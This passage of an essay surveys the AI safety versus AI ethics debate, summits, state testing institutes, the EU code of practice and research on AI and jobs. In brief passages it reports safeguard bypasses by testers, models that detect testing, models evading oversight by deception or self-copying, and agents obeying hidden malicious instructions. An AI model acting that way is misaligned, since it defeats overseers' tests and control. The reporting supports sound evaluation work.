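The second step looks far more plausible now than it did to the White House in 2016. The third is harder to judge because a real system's goals depend on how its developers train it, and Häggström admitted that the theory behind this step is less certain than a mathematical theorem. Someone who finds all three steps fairly likely can accept that present harms are more certain and still reject the critics' conclusion. That conclusion also requires the premise that a certain harm should come before a much larger but less certain one.

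The opposite complaint is that work on present harms leaves the largest risk unaddressed. A company could remove all racial bias from a model and still be unable to shut it down if it resisted. Audits find failures and get companies to correct them, as happened after *Gender Shades*, but people might not survive the failures that safety researchers fear most. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the pause letter, worried about a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

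Safety researchers seldom conclude from this that ethicists should be quiet. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to give up public attention, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Hinton's comparison was one of the few examples he could give from the safety side. This is one participant's impression, but it fits with the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), which argued for talking about present harms as well.

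A critic can reply that ordinary work on present systems also reduces the larger risk. Careless design, weak regulation and malicious use all make a catastrophe more likely, and society has other good reasons to correct them. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this holds for many serious risks, but object that somebody still has to study the extreme scenarios to learn which human failings matter most in them.

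### The case from expected value

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature*'s editors that the worse an accident would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aircraft have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. He argued that anyone who wants to set such a risk aside has to show that it is extraordinarily small and allow for the chance of being wrong.

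The case for spending money on long-term research goes a step further and compares *expected value*, the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. Imagine a foundation with $10 million and two proposals. One would correct a hospital program that is otherwise going to cause 100 deaths, and has a 90 percent chance of success:

0.9 × 100 = 90 lives saved on average.

The other would pay for research on controlling very capable machines. Let *p* be the probability that such machines kill all 8 billion people alive, and *r* the share of that risk that the research removes. If *p* is 1 percent and *r* is one ten-thousandth, then:

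*p* × *r* × 8 billion = 0.01 × 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives saved on average.

The second proposal comes out almost 90 times better, although it has only one chance in a million of making any difference. Longtermists would also count the people who could live later if humanity survived. With a trillion such people, the average rises to about a million lives.

Critics of this reasoning object partly to the probabilities, which I'd have to invent in any such example. If the research removes only a billionth of the risk, it saves 0.08 lives on average, and the hospital saves far more. If the research helps companies build dangerous machines sooner, it does more harm than good.

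Price replied that risk managers always work with rough and disputed estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that its seals might fail in the cold, although they had no large trials to rely on. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while the agency's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price conceded that the people who warned about the seals had designed them, whereas nobody has yet built the machine Hinton fears.

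Price also considered *Pascal's mugging*, the objection that anyone could demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster, however unlikely. He thought it irrelevant here because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median estimate for an outcome such as extinction was 5 percent. That is an estimate of *p*, but the choice between the two proposals depends just as much on *r*, and a survey about the danger doesn't show whether a particular grant would reduce it. Price's principle gives *Nature* a good reason not to dismiss the subject, but it is much less useful for deciding how a foundation should divide its money.

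The other disagreement is about whose losses count. Gebru and colleagues called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and wanted immigrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers to have a say in decisions about AI. Leaving out future people doesn't change the result of the example, however, because all 8,000 lives are those of people alive today. Häggström still considers the longtermist argument valid, but he has lost enthusiasm for using it in public because he thinks the danger to living people is reason enough.

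A deeper objection is that different people's losses should not be added together at all. If a court wrongly jails a man because of a faulty risk score, he has a claim against that court, and larger losses elsewhere do not cancel it. Governments already act on both totals and individual claims. They decide on flood defences partly by counting lives, and they compensate a wrongly convicted prisoner without asking whether the money would save more people elsewhere.

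### Shared demands and what followed

In 2023, the two sides called for some of the same laws in the pause letter and the reply from Gebru and colleagues.

| | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic media** | Watermarks and records of origin | Clear disclosure to the public |
| **Liability** | For harm that AI causes | Builders answer for their products' outputs |
| **Transparency** | Outside audits and certification | Disclosure of training data and model designs |
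| **Who decides** | Not unelected technology leaders | Not them or academics alone; the people most affected should have a say |
| **Training of larger models** | Pause for at least six months | No request for a pause |
| **Exploited workers** | Not mentioned | Protection by law |

The Future of Life Institute repeated the demands for audits and liability in a policy paper that April. The Center for AI Safety went further and endorsed its critics' proposals by name in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. It backed AI Now's arguments that the developer of a general-purpose model should not escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer, and that regulation should cover a model's development as well as its uses. It also supported the human oversight required by the European Union's draft AI Act.

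The centre had its own reasons. It expected liability to help victims of biased software, but also to make companies put safety first, and it hoped that closer scrutiny of training data would slow the development of more capable systems. This is close to the "incompletely theorized agreement" that Stix and Maas had recommended.

The companies did not pause. In the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its framework for ethical AI. The Future of Life Institute saw these as part of the same momentum, though the timing does not show that the letter caused them. In October 2023 the institute joined Encode Justice in an open letter whose title referred to "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued that month, covered bias, fraud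 and job losses, while a British summit a few days later emphasised existential risk.

The institute's later demands were stricter and broader. In September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people signed, about four times as many as had signed the pause letter. In its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, the institute warned against replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, concerns that Gebru and colleagues had accused it of neglecting. Bender remained critical of the warnings themselves. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*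 (2026).

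## Government summits and institutes: from safety to security and impact

The British summit of November 2023, held by Rishi Sunak's government at Bletchley Park, was the first of four large international meetings on AI. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants, set out two priorities for discussion in advance: misuse, such as a criminal getting help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials did not want to play down misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but they thought other international bodies and national policies would deal with those better.

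This division of labour was reasonable, provided somebody did the other half of the work. For that half, the British government issued a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply some general principles and proposed no new law.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attendee list has 46 universities, academies and civil-society groups and 40 companies and related bodies. It includes AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League (founded by Joy Buolamwini), the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, but no trade unions.

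On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter to Sunak. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, Britain's union federation, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harms were people losing jobs because of an algorithm and lenders profiling people by postcode. AI Now signed although it had been invited to the summit. The signatories argued that tackling present risks would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

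The signatories' complaint about the guest list is hard to answer, since they included unions representing tens of millions of workers. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* added that attention brings power, and that well-funded organisations were already working on catastrophic risks.

The discussions were somewhat broader than the letter had warned. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables. Participants in one, on the integration of AI into society, used the language of long-term safety to describe social risks, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants in another, on loss of control, agreed that current models posed no existential risk but could not rule it out for later ones, and they mentioned a possible pause in some development. A group of scientists warned about concentration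 of power and wanted the sellers of AI to have to prove it safe.

Little of this got into the agreement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) has a paragraph recognising that fairness, bias mitigation and privacy need attention, but the governments' plans for joint work cover only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Still, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it.

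### From Seoul to New Delhi

In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration, an annex on safety science and a longer statement by ministers. The ministers were more specific about danger than their colleagues at Bletchley had been, describing "severe risks" from a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China attended, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but did not sign the ministers' statement.

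Sixteen companies made their own promises, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each would decide which risks were unacceptable, test its models for them, and not develop or release a model whose risks it could not sufficiently reduce. The weakness is that each company sets its own limit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explains that governments hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready for the next summit. The Paris summit's statement contained none.

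Neither "bias" nor "discrimination" appears in any of the Seoul texts. On work, the ministers wanted to retrain people as "confident users and developers of AI", which offers little help to workers whose jobs have been automated.

France's summit in February 2025 moved much further towards social and economic impacts. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes, including public-service AI and the future of work, and says that more than 800 people had joined preparatory groups. About 60 countries signed the final statement. Its priorities, reproduced on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, include making AI good for workers and "avoiding market concentration". The signatories also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. On paper, the main programme now included several of the Bletchley protesters' concerns.

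The safety researchers now felt neglected. Yoshua Bengio wrote that the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Dario Amodei called it a "missed opportunity", the phrase civil-society groups had used about Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, as CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports. Britain and the United States did refuse, but for different reasons. Britain cited national security, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned delegates against excessive regulation.

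Researchers on present harms were also dissatisfied. In *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025), David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute in London, said the statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms", or the inequality between large technology companies and poorer countries. Jessica Galissaire of the think tank Renaissance Numérique thought the signatories had committed only to more talking. Attention at Paris had moved away from safety, but much of it went to investment. President Macron used the slogan "plug, baby, plug" to advertise France's electricity supply to AI companies.

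Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the Paris summit's move away from safety. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he called existential risk a distraction from weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. He criticized the Seoul summit for leaving out almost everything except safety, which isn't quite fair, since Seoul gave innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety. The dangers he considered real are also close to what the Bletchley hosts called misuse, and the risk he wanted to drop was loss of control.

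The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Its declaration, which Bhavsar (2026) reprints in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, covers access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy use. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "bias". Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recommends voluntary, industry-led measures. This may be why the United States, Britain and China could all endorse it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 endorsing countries and organisations, three more than when the summit closed.

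| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agenda** | Misuse and loss of control | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Public services, work, culture, trust, governance | Access, growth, skills |
| **Guests** | About 100 people; no union listed | Governments, companies, a few civil-society groups | More than 800 people in preparatory groups | Heads of state, company chiefs, policymakers |
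| **Signed by** | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 and the EU. Company promises: 16 firms | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | 88 countries and organisations at the close |
| **Jobs** | Left to other bodies | Retraining | A main theme | Retraining |
| **Bias** | Named in a list of issues | Not named | General promises of "inclusive" and "ethical" AI | Not named |
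| **Market power** | A warning at one roundtable | Access to AI for small firms | A promise to avoid concentration | Cheaper access for poorer countries |

Access to computing power matters a great deal to a country that has almost none. But wider access doesn't necessarily weaken the companies that supply it, and may bring them more customers. In New Delhi, several leading developers promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that governments could see what was happening to work. This promise was also voluntary, but it was more useful on jobs than the summit's declaration.

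### What the state institutes test

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test advanced models. Neither institute could compel companies to provide their models, but under voluntary agreements the two jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

To test a model, staff may ask it questions about chemistry or biology and compare its answers with those of specialists. They also give it tasks on an isolated computer, such as breaking into a practice network, and write prompts meant to get past its safeguards. In December 2025 the British institute published results from two years of such tests. Models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system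 they examined, though this took more than seven hours on one newer model, compared with ten minutes on an earlier one. So models were becoming more capable of causing harm, while safeguards were also improving, at least where a company had put in the effort.

In its first months the British institute had also studied bias. Researchers asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who was good at French and history. When they described the parents as wealthy, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time. When they described the parents as less wealthy, it did so 13 percent of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. Like *Gender Shades*, the test compared results across groups, but it used fictional teenagers rather than photographs of real people.

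On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In a passage MacCarthy quotes, it said the new name reflected risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

MacCarthy approved of the new name but thought, with good reason, that it would be unfortunate to give bias a lower priority. A company that buys a general-purpose model to sort job applications cannot easily correct what the model learned in training, and thousands of other employers may be using the same model. If bias were left to each industry's regulators, as the Bletchley hosts had proposed, they would all have to find a fault that one laboratory might have caught.

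The government singled out bias for exclusion, but the change was otherwise smaller than the name suggests. The institute continued its technical research on loss of control, and in July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also still studied some effects on society. In one survey it found that a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and its researchers tested how far chatbots could change people's political opinions.

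Much of the institute's best-known work in 2026 has been on cyberattacks. In April it tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first entry to full control. It was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The practice network had no defenders watching it, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into, though many companies are not well guarded.

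The United States dropped the word "safety" a little later. *WIRED* reported in March 2025 that the American institute's research partners had been given new instructions to reduce "ideological bias", with references to AI safety and fairness removed. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as an end to censorship and regulation in the name of national security, but kept cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among the center's subjects.

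The American centre still measures bias, but it means something else by the word. When it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models. It also found that agents built on them were far more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. These are legitimate things for a government to test, but neither test would show whether a model marks down job applicants who write in African American English.

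In 2026 the centre has been working on standards for AI agents, including how to identify them and keep attackers from hijacking them. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump and AI CEOs sign AI safety pact* (2026), the companies that signed the White House pact in September agreed to have "independent auditors" check whether their systems work as the designers intended. This test is close to a definition of alignment, and an auditor who applied it strictly would not object to a surveillance system that did what its makers wanted.

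### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. Bengio chaired it, and about 100 experts wrote the 298-page first full edition, as Wildeford describes in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. The second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Both editions sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread use even without an attack or malfunction. The risks listed under those headings changed a good deal between editions.

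| | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Much the same, with more on crime |
| **Malfunctions** | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| **Systemic risks** | Labour markets, the gap in research between countries, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour markets, human autonomy |

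The first edition treated bias and loss of control as two kinds of malfunction, which made sense to an engineer because in both cases the system does something its makers did not intend. The category suited critics such as Kate Crawford less well, since a program that accurately reproduces an unfair hiring record has not malfunctioned. The second edition dropped the section on bias, explaining that it concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities.

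Market concentration also lost its section. The first edition had treated it largely as a reliability problem. If banks, hospitals and armies all depend on a few models, one flaw can make them fail together. That danger is real and would be familiar to technical safety researchers, but people also worry that a monopolist could set prices, wages and terms for everyone else, even if its model never failed.

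Bengio and his colleagues reported that economists disagree about whether new jobs will replace those lost to AI. They found no effect on total employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were getting better at some of them, such as working for long periods without supervision. Models had also become more likely to detect when they were being tested, which is a problem for the state institutes because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them.

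The two subjects therefore get similar treatment, with evidence first and then the disagreements, but the type of evidence differs. Labour economists can check their predictions against next year's payroll data, and if the pessimists were right, a government can still respond with taxes, retraining and compensation. A permanent loss of control over AI would be impossible to correct afterwards, which is the main argument for studying it before there is much to measure.

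The new section on autonomy covers less dramatic harms, such as dependence on chatbots and the loss of skills. In one Polish study, doctors used to AI assistance during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 percent before AI was introduced. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have contributed to the drop. If the result holds up, it matters to both agendas, because patients are worse off now and the people meant to catch the AI's mistakes are becoming less able to do so.

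### Europe's code of practice

Unlike the summit agreements, the EU's AI Act is legally binding, and it covers general-purpose models as well as particular uses. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers of these models can comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all of these developers. The chapter on safety and security is for companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

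Companies that follow this last chapter must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

For each one, the company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, adds safeguards, and reports to the AI Office, the supervisor within the European Commission.

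Discrimination was on the equivalent list in the first draft, in November 2024. By the third draft, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final version still requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and gives non-discrimination and concentration of power as examples. But each company judges for itself which of these other risks are systemic, and if it concludes that bias in its model is not, the chapter requires no further assessment of that bias.

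The Act offers a legal argument for taking discrimination off the compulsory list. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models also discriminate. But the definition also includes harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the list without stretching the law very far.

Rights groups objected to the code. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting in March 2025 because it did too little to protect reliable information. The European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become optional. One answer is that the Act addresses discrimination elsewhere, by requiring developers of hiring, credit and welfare systems to check their data for bias, but this became less convincing in May 2026, when EU negotiators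 agreed to postpone those duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

Safety researchers had more influence on the text. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it, and Marietje Schaake, who had led the Bletchley roundtable on society, chaired another. But safety researchers didn't get everything they wanted either. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, complained that officials would see a company's safety documents only once the model was on the market, when it might be too late to prevent harm.

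Most of the large Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which includes assessing whether models might escape human control. It rejected the rules on using copyrighted work to train models, calling them an overreach.

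## Jobs: what economists, AI companies and safety researchers study

Unemployment is not among the four risks that Europe's code of practice requires AI developers to assess, but the public worries about it. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* quotes polls in which 70 percent of Americans said they believe AI will reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent about a year earlier. Academic economists, critics of the industry, AI companies and long-term researchers all study jobs, though they often ask different questions.

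Estimates of how many people use AI at work depend on what the surveys count. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but 16 percent used it daily. About a quarter of businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. A count of businesses gives small firms the same weight as large ones, and it probably misses some employees who use a chatbot on their own.

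### Scoring what AI could do

Economists who study which jobs AI might affect usually start with O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, had people and GPT-4 rate these tasks for "exposure". A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half if the model would need extra software to do so (Meng and Chen, 2026, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*). If an occupation has ten tasks, four that meet this standard with the model alone and four that would need the software, its exposure is (4 + ½ × 4) / 10 = 0.6.

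Better-paid occupations tend to get higher scores, which reverses the pattern in the estimates Jason Furman used in 2016. But a high score does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. A law firm that drafts contracts in half the time may employ fewer lawyers, or it may cut its prices and get more work. The score also does not measure whether anyone uses AI for the task.

Two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, addressed this last problem in March 2026 with a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if people often use Claude for it at work, and gives the task half weight if Claude helps with it rather than doing all of it. Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that actual use was a fraction of what the models could do in theory. According to TechInformed, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but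 they did find tentative evidence that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25. Their measure is only a partly independent check on the older one, because it starts from the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues judged feasible.

### Following young workers through payrolls

Researchers combine the scores with employment records to find out whether exposed jobs are disappearing. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who signed the 2015 open letter, did this with payroll data from ADP, which runs payroll for employers. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure and compared workers of different ages.

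They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (89/110 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

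The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. It was largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from experience, and that new graduates have mostly the first kind.

They do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and one of their checks gives reason for caution. Without any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 17.9 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth. After they accounted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the difference fell to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3, so it is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt the job market for graduates, or AI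 may hurt graduates in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

Meng and Chen raised another difficulty by looking at earlier recessions. They used official statistics on employment by industry and measured changes in logarithms, where −0.10 is a fall of roughly 10 percent. By the end of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 24 had changed by −0.143 in exposed industries and +0.082 in others, a difference of −0.225. For workers aged 35 to 44, the difference was about −0.047. Exposure therefore seems to have hurt younger workers more than older ones, with a gap of −0.178 between the two differences.

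The equivalent figure was −0.168 after the 2001 recession and −0.193 after the 2008 recession, so a gap of this size can appear without AI. In those recessions, however, employment also fell among older workers in the exposed industries, whereas this time it seems to have held steady. Meng and Chen's results also depend on the method. In the government's monthly household survey they found a gap of −0.127, but it shrank to −0.020 when they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

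### Why the national totals look calm

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab have looked for a change in the whole labour market. Their main measure is a dissimilarity index, which compares the share of workers in each occupation at two dates:

*D* = ½ Σ |*s*ᵢ(later) − *s*ᵢ(earlier)|

If an economy's workforce shifts from 50 percent clerks, 30 percent nurses and 20 percent builders to 45, 30 and 25 percent, *D* is half of 5 + 0 + 5, or 5 percentage points. This means 5 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

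By October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, the mix of US jobs had changed slightly faster than it did when the internet was spreading. The faster change began before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The Yale Budget Lab has since repeated the analysis, and its 14 October 2026 edition again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

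The index can stay the same even when young workers have a serious problem. For example, it does not change if a firm hires 40-year-old programmers instead of 23-year-olds. Young workers are also a small part of the workforce, so job losses among them have less effect on total employment. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), workers under 30 are a quarter of the workforce, and a fall of about 8 percent in their employment reduces total employment by only about 2 percent.

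The evidence on new graduates conflicts more directly. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had employment rates 5 percentage points lower at the start of their careers, and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into low-paying industries. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, compared with the previous four summers. The result was the same when the count included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

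The definition of unemployment explains some of the conflict. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, so the effect appears only in earnings figures. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI may affect the American economy by slowing hiring without raising unemployment. There are also some signs of layoffs. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) track unemployment insurance claims in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as suggestive evidence that California employers are dismissing more college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

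The evidence is fairly strong that young people are having more trouble entering occupations exposed to AI, but weaker that AI is the main reason. The second claim would be better supported if the gap kept growing without a recession.

### What conversations with Claude reveal

Companies that sell AI have information about how people use it, which payroll records don't show. For the Economic Index, which Anthropic began publishing in February 2025, Claude answers set questions about a sample of anonymised conversations, such as what task each one concerns and how much of it the user delegated. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the task with little further input, as in "translate this document", and as augmentation if the user and the AI work on it together. Augmentation was slightly more common in conversations from November 2025, at 52 percent, according to PYMNTS's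 *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) linked these records to a survey of about 9,700 users, drawing up to 20 sessions for each person. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job, but over a third saw a more than 60 percent chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs. People early in their careers were the most worried. Users who delegated the most to Claude were the most hopeful about their pay and prospects.

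That last result offers little reassurance, because the survey reached people who already use Claude regularly. About 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women. Someone whose employer has replaced her with Claude is unlikely to be among the respondents. The conversations have a similar limit, because they don't show whether an automated translation took work from a translator or was one that nobody would have paid for.

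Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with business customers at 58 companies. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position, according to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026). About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. One company decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves. Neely points out that juniors learn to question the results by writing and defending such queries, and calls the study "a signal rather than a census". Its findings on hiring agree with the payroll data, which came from a different kind of source.

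### Economists inside the companies

OpenAI's economic research grew partly out of long-term concerns. Until October 2024 it belonged to a team called AGI Readiness, which considered how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced when he left that OpenAI was disbanding it, as Fortune (2024) reported. The economists moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

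One of them, Tom Cunningham, left OpenAI in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four people told *WIRED* anonymously that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI responded that it had only widened the team's scope.

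Outsiders have no good way to settle this. When Google objected to the paper on language models, readers could eventually see the paper and judge the objection. But they can't examine a study that a company never starts or quietly drops, and without such studies, the published ones may give a misleading picture even if each is accurate.

Anthropic has published results that look unflattering. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. The share fell from nearly 30 percent to 9 percent after March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). But a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean far fewer junior hires. A company that hired 30 juniors among 100 people one year and 27 among 300 the next would show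 the same drop, despite hiring almost as many juniors.

Researchers interviewed by the Guardian also questioned the motives behind the report, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A finding that AI agents do the work of junior staff is a warning to students, but it also advertises the agents to employers. However, companies that fear regulation may want to play down job losses, so it's hard to guess which way their interests will bias the results.

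Independent economists depend on company research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used scores partly developed at OpenAI to decide which jobs were exposed to AI. To judge whether AI was replacing work or assisting with it, they used Anthropic's records, which no government survey could have supplied. But Anthropic chooses the sample, the questions and the publication date, and outsiders can't read the private conversations to check whether Claude classified them correctly. TechEquity, which reviewed 28 widely cited studies, considers AI companies' data insufficient on its own and wants researchers to add evidence from workers and from businesses that adopt AI. The usage data that developers promised in New Delhi would help if outside economists could decide which questions to study with it.

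### Conditions of work, and a world without it

Most of this research is about the number of jobs, but social-impact researchers have paid more attention to what the jobs are like, including those that AI creates. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya employed by the contractor Sama earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that kept such material out of ChatGPT. A technical safety measure therefore depended on the kind of work that DAIR's data workers later investigated.

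Software that manages people is also common outside Uber and Amazon. In an OECD survey published in 2025, about 90 percent of US managers said their firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. More than a quarter of the managers who used such programs had trouble following the software's logic, so they would struggle to explain a decision to the person it affected.

In Anthropic's interviews, 55 percent of the AI uses with a clear benefit increased the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs, but only 7 percent benefited workers directly, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Some managers used AI-generated reports on workloads and errors to ask staff immediately why they had slowed down. At one company, employees hid how much time they saved because they would rather spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Cawley's *The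 underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (2026) highlights the finding that workers can feel watched when their leaders push AI.

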